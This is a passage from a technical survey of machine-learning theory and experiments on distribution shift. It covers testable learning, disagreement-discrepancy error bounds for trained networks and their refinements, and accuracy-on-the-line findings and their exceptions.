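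The equivalence also transfers known hardness results. Without assumptions on the source, TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), a long-standing open problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable. A learner that only has random examples therefore probably needs to assume a Gaussian or similar source. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues showed that a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time with any source if it can request labels for inputs it chooses before it receives the test set.

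### Accepting small shifts

Goel and colleagues (2024) observed in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that earlier algorithms either needed intractable subroutines or could reject everything after a tiny shift. They gave efficient PQ learners for structured sources, and TDS learners that tolerate moderate shifts. Their method removes outliers from the test data, but it requires the enclosing polynomials to have a small average *squared* gap, which can force a much higher degree.

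*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only a small average gap. Its algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial that is much larger on average over the target inputs that h labels 1 than over the source inputs that h labels 1. It refuses to predict on inputs where the polynomial exceeds a threshold, which removes far more of the target than of the source, and then repeats the search. It does the same for inputs that h labels 0. For DNF formulas of size s with uniform bits, this reduces the running time at constant accuracy from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s).

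If the best function for both distributions has source error λ_P, the error bound for accepted inputs includes the term λ_P/η, where η is the fraction of source inputs that the selector may refuse. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that in some problems either the error or the refusal rate must be of order √λ_P. In the realizable case, where f belongs to H, λ_P is zero and this trade-off disappears.

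The tolerant TDS learners must accept when the total variation distance between source and target is small. This requirement is natural but narrow, since it does not cover harmless shifts such as from even to odd numbers. Universal testers come closer to accepting shifts based on whether they are harmless, but only for a few geometric classes.

### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS learners for neural networks. These learners predict numbers instead of classes, with error measured as the root-mean-square difference. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded weights, they run in polynomial time if the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their tails. The target inputs can have any distribution, but the labels must be bounded or have bounded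 moments.

The learner builds a list of features from both samples and checks that the average squared value along every direction in feature space is nearly the same in source and target. The ratio of these values determines the transfer modulus in linear regression, so the test extends that calculation to functions that are linear only in the new features.

The results also cover deeper networks, but the bound on the running time becomes very large. For general networks of depth 3 with 10 units in the first hidden layer and ε = 0.1, it is 2 to a power of more than 1,000, before constants. The learner fits a kind of polynomial regression, so its certificate applies to that regression and not to a network already trained by gradient descent.

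*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) suggests why a test for large networks will be difficult. Stavropoulos proved that, in a strengthened form of TDS learning where H need not contain f, the number of examples required depends on the Rademacher complexity of H, which measures how well functions in H can match random labels. If a network can fit random labels on all the available inputs, its class has the highest possible complexity on that sample, so a guarantee over the whole class would need far more data. Testing only a small neighbourhood of the trained network might avoid this, but developers would first have to prove that the neighbourhood contains the true function.

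## Measured bounds on trained neural networks

The testing algorithms have proofs, but they certify only classifiers built for the purpose. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) bound the target error of a network already trained by gradient descent, using labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Their bound depends on one assumption, which they cannot prove in general but were able to check on benchmarks.

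### A critic in place of the true function

The disagreement discrepancy of two functions is the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source:

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h≠h′) − P(h≠h′).

If the second function is the true function f, Δ(h, f) is the gap in the first line of the classical proof, so the target error equals the source error plus Δ(h, f). This identity holds for any number of labels, and f does not have to belong to any particular class. But developers cannot measure Δ(h, f) without target labels.

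Rosenfeld and Garg replace f with a second classifier c, the critic. They train it to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with h on target inputs, and then assume that

Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, c).

For example, suppose a network has a source error of 5 per cent, and its critic disagrees with it on 2 per cent of source inputs and 32 per cent of target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is 30 percentage points, so the bound on the target error is 35 per cent. The bound assumes that some simple critic has a discrepancy at least as large as that of the true labels. The argument for this assumption is that nobody chose the true labels to make this network fail.

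If the critic class contains f and training finds the best critic, the assumption holds and the bound is the disparity discrepancy bound. If the class can fit any labels on the pooled inputs, the discrepancy on those inputs is again one, so the bound is vacuous.

Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic on one part of the data and measure its discrepancy on another. Across their data sets, the average discrepancy was 0.83 on the training part but only 0.33 on the held-out part. The lower figure is for the critic that training found, and training may have missed a better one. Measuring on held-out data therefore makes the bound useful but no longer guaranteed to be valid.

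The held-out data also keep the sampling error small. With n_P source inputs and n_Q target inputs, the theorem adds

√( (n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_P · n_Q) )

to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The richness of the critic class does not appear, because the critic is already fixed when the counting starts. With 10,000 inputs from each side and 99 per cent confidence, the added term is about 0.034. Some of the benchmark shifts have as few as 68 target inputs, which raises it to about 0.19.

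Adding the source error to both sides of the assumption turns it into the bound, so the theorem proves only the sampling part. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge this, but argue that every method that uses unlabelled data needs some assumption, and that theirs is at least simple enough for a developer to judge when it might fail.

### Results on image benchmarks

The tests used 11 collections of images. These included satellite photographs from later years than the training data, tumour tissue from new hospitals, real photographs for a network trained on synthetic ones, and standard photographs with added frost or blur. Four others came from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and had different subtypes of each class in the source and target. The networks were standard types with 18 to 121 layers.

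Rosenfeld and Garg compared linear critics that use all the features the network computes before its last layer with linear critics that use only the logits, the network's final scores for each label. A critic that uses only the logits has fewer ways to disagree, so its bound is tighter but more likely to be false.

They also tested four estimators that predict target accuracy without trying to bound it:

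- **Average confidence** uses the average probability that the network gives to its chosen label.
- **Difference of confidences** subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target from the source accuracy.
- **Average thresholded confidence** first finds a confidence threshold that matches the source accuracy. If the network is right on 90 per cent of source inputs, the threshold is the level that 90 per cent of them exceed. If only 75 per cent of target inputs exceed it, the predicted target accuracy is 75 per cent.
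- **Confidence optimal transport** measures how far the network's predicted probabilities on the target are from the true labels of a source sample.

In the table, a prediction is valid if the true error is no higher than the predicted error. The gap is the average absolute difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. Rosenfeld and Garg report domain-adversarial networks separately.

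| Method | Valid, other training | Gap, other training | Valid, domain-adversarial | Gap, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 | 3% | 10.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.6 | 2% | 10.8 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 29% | 6.7 | 13% | 8.5 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% | 7.0 | 17% | 8.1 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
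| Critic on logits | 99% | 14.9 | 75% | 9.5 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 76% | 8.9 | 43% | 6.4 |

An unbiased estimator should overestimate accuracy about half the time. Average thresholded confidence overestimated it 71 per cent of the time, and the other three estimators did so more often. They also tended to overestimate it by more when the true accuracy was lower, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

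The comparison is fairer if the estimators are made more conservative. Rosenfeld and Garg did this by subtracting a fixed amount from each prediction. They chose the amount that made 95 per cent of predictions valid across all but one of the data sets, then tested it on the remaining one. With this adjustment, confidence optimal transport was valid 94.4 per cent of the time with a gap of 14.0 points, slightly smaller than the gap for the critic on logits. So the critic's advantage lies mainly in the last few per cent of cases. When the adjusted estimator's predictions were invalid, they overestimated accuracy by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic.

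The critic class can also be too small. Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic to the directions in which the features vary most. As they kept fewer directions, the bounds became tighter but eventually were false for many shifts. Critics with too few directions also took longer to learn to agree with the network on the source, so they turned this warning sign into a score for deciding how many directions to drop. A strict cut-off gave a gap of about 14 points with 96 per cent of bounds valid, and a lenient one gave 10 points with 73 per cent valid.

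Domain-adversarial training can make the bound fail because it lowers Δ without necessarily lowering the target error. A critic's agreement with h can be used to tell source from target inputs, and this works better the larger Δ is. The training makes those inputs hard to tell apart, which forces Δ down for every critic. In Zhao and colleagues' interval example, the aligned source and target are identical, so every critic has a disagreement discrepancy of zero. The bound is then zero for a classifier that gets every target input wrong.

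With target labels, Rosenfeld and Garg could also check the assumption afterwards. If the measured target error is further below the bound than sampling error can explain, the assumption must be true for that shift. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, on shifts with at least 500 target inputs, this test confirmed the assumption in 56 per cent of cases for critics on features and 26 per cent for critics on logits, and left the rest undecided. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the test needs a margin of about 7 points at the confidence level they used, so it rarely confirms a tight bound, even a correct one.

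### Disagreement where source and target overlap

The critic's two objectives conflict wherever source and target inputs overlap. Suppose one region contains all the target inputs and 80 per cent of the source inputs, with the same distribution within it. A critic that disagrees with h throughout this region and agrees with it elsewhere has a disagreement discrepancy of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If h has a source error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21. But the target error cannot exceed 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125, even if all the source errors fall inside the region. To reach 0.2, the critic must disagree with h on 80 per cent of the source inputs, where h is nearly always right.

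Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD* (short for "overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy"), try to remove this excess. They train another classifier to distinguish source from target inputs. When training the critic, they weight each target input by the probability this classifier assigns to "target". An input equally likely to have come from either distribution counts half as much as one clearly from the target, so the critic gains less by disagreeing there.

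Mishra and Liu's theorem treats the overlap as a region with a sharp edge and assumes that the probability that an input falls there and h gets it wrong is no higher under the target than under the source. This assumption is slightly false in the example above, where the probability can be 0.0125 under the target and 0.01 under the source. It is much further off for the shift from the full range to the narrow window. The whole target then lies in the overlap, so a rule with source error 0.01 gets a bound of 0.01, although its target error is 0.1. The weights that Mishra and Liu use in practice are safer than their theorem in this case, because inputs in the window are ten times as dense in the target as in the source and so keep a weight of about 0.91.

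Mishra and Liu reran the earlier experiments on nearly the same image collections. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods:

| Critic | Valid, original method | Valid, ODD | Gap, original method | Gap, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On features | 100% | 98.9% | 28.4 | 25.4 |
| On logits | 98.9% | 93.4% | 15.3 | 11.9 |

The improvement was largest when target accuracy was high, probably because the overlap was also large. But these were supposed to be 99 per cent bounds, and with logits 6.6 per cent of them failed, overestimating accuracy by about 3 points on average. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap.

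They also tested both methods on one text dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with comments that mention Black people as the target. The classifier's accuracy was about 75 per cent on the source and 65 per cent on the target. The original method guaranteed a target accuracy of about 58 per cent, and ODD guaranteed about 63 per cent.

### A flaw in the critic's training

Gradient descent cannot maximize a count of disagreements directly, because a count does not change smoothly with the critic's weights. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that should have its minimum where the disagreement discrepancy is largest. A poor surrogate can keep training from finding the best critic, and then the measured discrepancy is too low and the bound looks tighter than it should. Ben-David and colleagues' early estimates of the discrepancy had the same weakness.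 Rosenfeld and Garg's critics reached an average discrepancy of 0.33 on held-out data, compared with 0.17 for critics trained with an older loss on the same data.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate loss is not Bayes-consistent when there are more than two labels. This means that minimizing it perfectly, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, does not always maximize the true disagreement discrepancy.

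The flaw is visible at a single input. Let p and q be the source and target densities there, and let K be the number of labels. The best critic disagrees with h whenever q is larger than p. Suppose the critic gives h's label a score that is t higher than its score for every other label. Up to a constant scale, the surrogate loss at this input is

p · ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−t)) + q · ln(1 + e^t).

The critic agrees with h when the best t is positive. The slope of the loss at t = 0 is q/2 − p(K − 1)/K, so the best t is positive when p/q is above K/(2K − 2). With ten labels, this threshold is about 0.56, so a critic that minimizes the loss perfectly agrees with h wherever the source is between 56 and 100 per cent as dense as the target, although it should disagree there. With two labels, the threshold is 1 and this error does not occur.

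Marchant and colleagues propose replacing the disagreement part of the loss with −ln(1 − s), where s is the probability the critic assigns to h's label. They repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with both losses. The new loss gave the larger disagreement discrepancy in almost 80 per cent of 130 combinations of shift and model. It also brought the share of false bounds closer to the intended value at most confidence levels, but both losses still produced too many false bounds at the strictest levels.

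In a harder test, they altered some of the target images to make the bound as wrong as possible. When they altered half of the images, the new loss found a larger discrepancy than the other two losses in every case. It also helped detect harmful shifts in heart-disease records with five severity levels. With only 10 target records, the area under the detection curve rose from 0.82 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

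Marchant and colleagues state that the new loss is Bayes-consistent for any number of labels, but this seems to require reading the critic's answer differently. With ten labels and an input where p/q is 0.8, the new loss is lowest when the critic gives h's label a probability of 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, however the remaining 0.56 is divided. If the critic spreads the 0.56 evenly over the other nine labels, h's label still has the highest probability, so the critic counts as agreeing with h when it should disagree. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever it gives h's label a probability below one half fixes this. The theorem also concerns unrestricted critics, while the experiments on bounds used linear ones, so the measured improvement is better evidence for the new loss than the proof is.

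ODD makes the critic disagree less where source and target overlap, while the new loss makes it disagree more. In the example with an overlap of 80 per cent and ten labels, the old loss has its minimum at a critic that agrees with h everywhere. The bound is then 0.01, slightly too low because the target error can be 0.0125. The exact maximum discrepancy gives a bound of 0.21, valid but far too high. Limiting the critic's source disagreement directly works better than either. The true function f disagrees with h on only 1 per cent of the source, so we can exclude every critic that disagrees on more. The largest remaining discrepancy is 0.0025, and the bound is exactly 0.0125. This applies the localized approach to a trained network, but the critic class must still contain f, or at least a critic whose discrepancy is at least as large as f's.

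### Target accuracy often follows source accuracy

A bound limits how far accuracy can fall but does not predict the actual drop. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that the drop is highly predictable for many benchmark shifts. They trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. The models often lay close to a straight line when plotted on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the probability below it.

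| Source | Target | Models | Share of variance explained by the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with Gaussian noise | – | 0.44 |

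(The wildlife figure is for networks that had first trained on ImageNet. Networks trained only on the wildlife photographs followed a different line, with an R² of 0.54.)

Changing a model's size, training length or amount of source data mostly moved it along a line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. These lines lay away from the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. A discrepancy bound makes target accuracy predictable only if it guarantees that target accuracy is close to source accuracy, so it cannot explain this pattern.

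Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that can. Each label is +1 or −1, and the inputs with label y are Gaussian with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, then has a source accuracy whose probit value is θ·μ/σ. The shift changes the mean to αμ + βv, where v is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to γσ. The new probit value is

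(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + β(θ·v)/(γσ).

In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the last term is of order 1/√d. The rest is a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a source accuracy of 95 per cent becomes 87.5 per cent on the target, and 99 per cent becomes 94.8 per cent.

The derivation requires a shift direction unrelated to the classifier, so an adversary who knew θ could choose a shift that breaks the line. It also requires noise of equal size in every direction. Real images vary more in some directions than in others, so the model predicts that plain Gaussian noise will disturb the line. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The model is not an example of realizable covariate shift, because the two classes overlap and the probability of a label given an input changes with the shift.

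Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other follows nearly the same line. Developers can fit this line by measuring agreement on unlabelled inputs, then use it to predict target accuracy without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg did not include this method, called agreement-on-the-line, in their comparison.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it and nine other estimators, including average thresholded confidence, on 29 target data sets and 1,444 trained models. The estimators ranked performance well when the shift was a synthetic corruption such as blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations or different groups of people. Most earlier evaluations had used synthetic corruptions, so they overstated how well the estimators work.

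### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues themselves found one of the clearest exceptions, in the tumour images from different hospitals. Among models with 95 per cent source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent (chance for this two-label task) to 95 per cent.

This range also gives a lower limit on the transfer modulus, the largest target error compatible with a given source error. For a class that contains all these models, the modulus at a source error of 0.05 is at least about 0.5. Any bound that uses only the class and the source error must therefore be at least about 0.5 for every one of them, including the model that errs on 5 per cent of the target. Ordinary training produced these models, so the looseness does not come from functions that no learner would return. A tighter bound requires information that distinguishes one trained model from another.

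Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher source accuracy can go with lower target accuracy. ("ID" and "OOD" mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They took ten networks trained on the tumour images and retrained only the last layer, with ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy. The pattern was clearer when they added a penalty that made groups of classifiers rely on different features. Target accuracy then rose with source accuracy up to a point and fell beyond it. They also found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other data sets.

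Their explanation is that some features predict the label in the source but mislead in the target. For example, cows might stand on grass in the training pictures and on sand in the test pictures. A model that relies more on the background then does better on the source and worse on the target. This shift can occur with f in H and the labelling rule unchanged, if the animal's shape determines the label and the background only correlates with the label in the source.

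Teney and colleagues also showed how a study could miss the inverse pattern. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared and left a vertical band, as in an earlier large study. Where the inverse pattern occurs, developers who choose the model with the highest source accuracy will also miss the model that performs best on the target.

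### Benchmarks as a selected sample

The conclusions researchers draw from a benchmark depend on which shifts they include in it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift in which misleading features do harm. If so, accuracy on the line results partly from the selection of shifts and does not show that such features are harmless in practice.

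Averaging over a target set can also hide failures inside it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of similar target examples on which the usual trend does not hold, and found such groups across widely used benchmarks. For example, suppose that switching to a model with higher source accuracy raises accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent on four fifths of the target and lowers it from 60 to 40 per cent on the rest. Overall target accuracy still rises, from 76 to 80 per cent.

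A bound on the overall target error can also hide a high error within a small group of inputs. Developers who know which inputs belong to the group can compute a separate bound for it, but the smaller sample makes that bound looser. With 10,000 source inputs and 500 target inputs, the sampling term at 99 per cent confidence is about 0.074.

The high share of valid critic bounds also comes from fewer independent cases than the number of results suggests, because Rosenfeld and Garg reused about 30 shifted target sets with different training methods. Even if the bound had held on 30 independent shifts drawn at random, a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent on other shifts would be consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence. The benchmark shifts were not drawn at random from the shifts that developers will meet, and most involve image classifiers. Mishra and Liu leave large language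 models to future work.

Worst-case theorems allow target error to vary widely among functions that fit the source. Only experiments could show how much it varies for the models people train and the shifts researchers have collected. It hardly varies on the new CIFAR-10 test set but varies enormously on the tumour images.

No estimator of target error can always be accurate, however well it does on benchmarks. In Johansson and colleagues' square, source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to tell whether the vertical or the horizontal rule is true. A network that uses the vertical rule has a target error of either zero or 100 per cent, so any estimate based on those data must be wrong by at least 50 points in one case. If the network's confidence depends only on the vertical coordinate, average thresholded confidence predicts perfect accuracy in both cases. A linear critic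 that uses the horizontal rule agrees with the network on the whole source and disagrees on the whole target. This gives an error bound of 100 per cent, which is exact if the horizontal rule is true and as loose as possible if the vertical rule is true.
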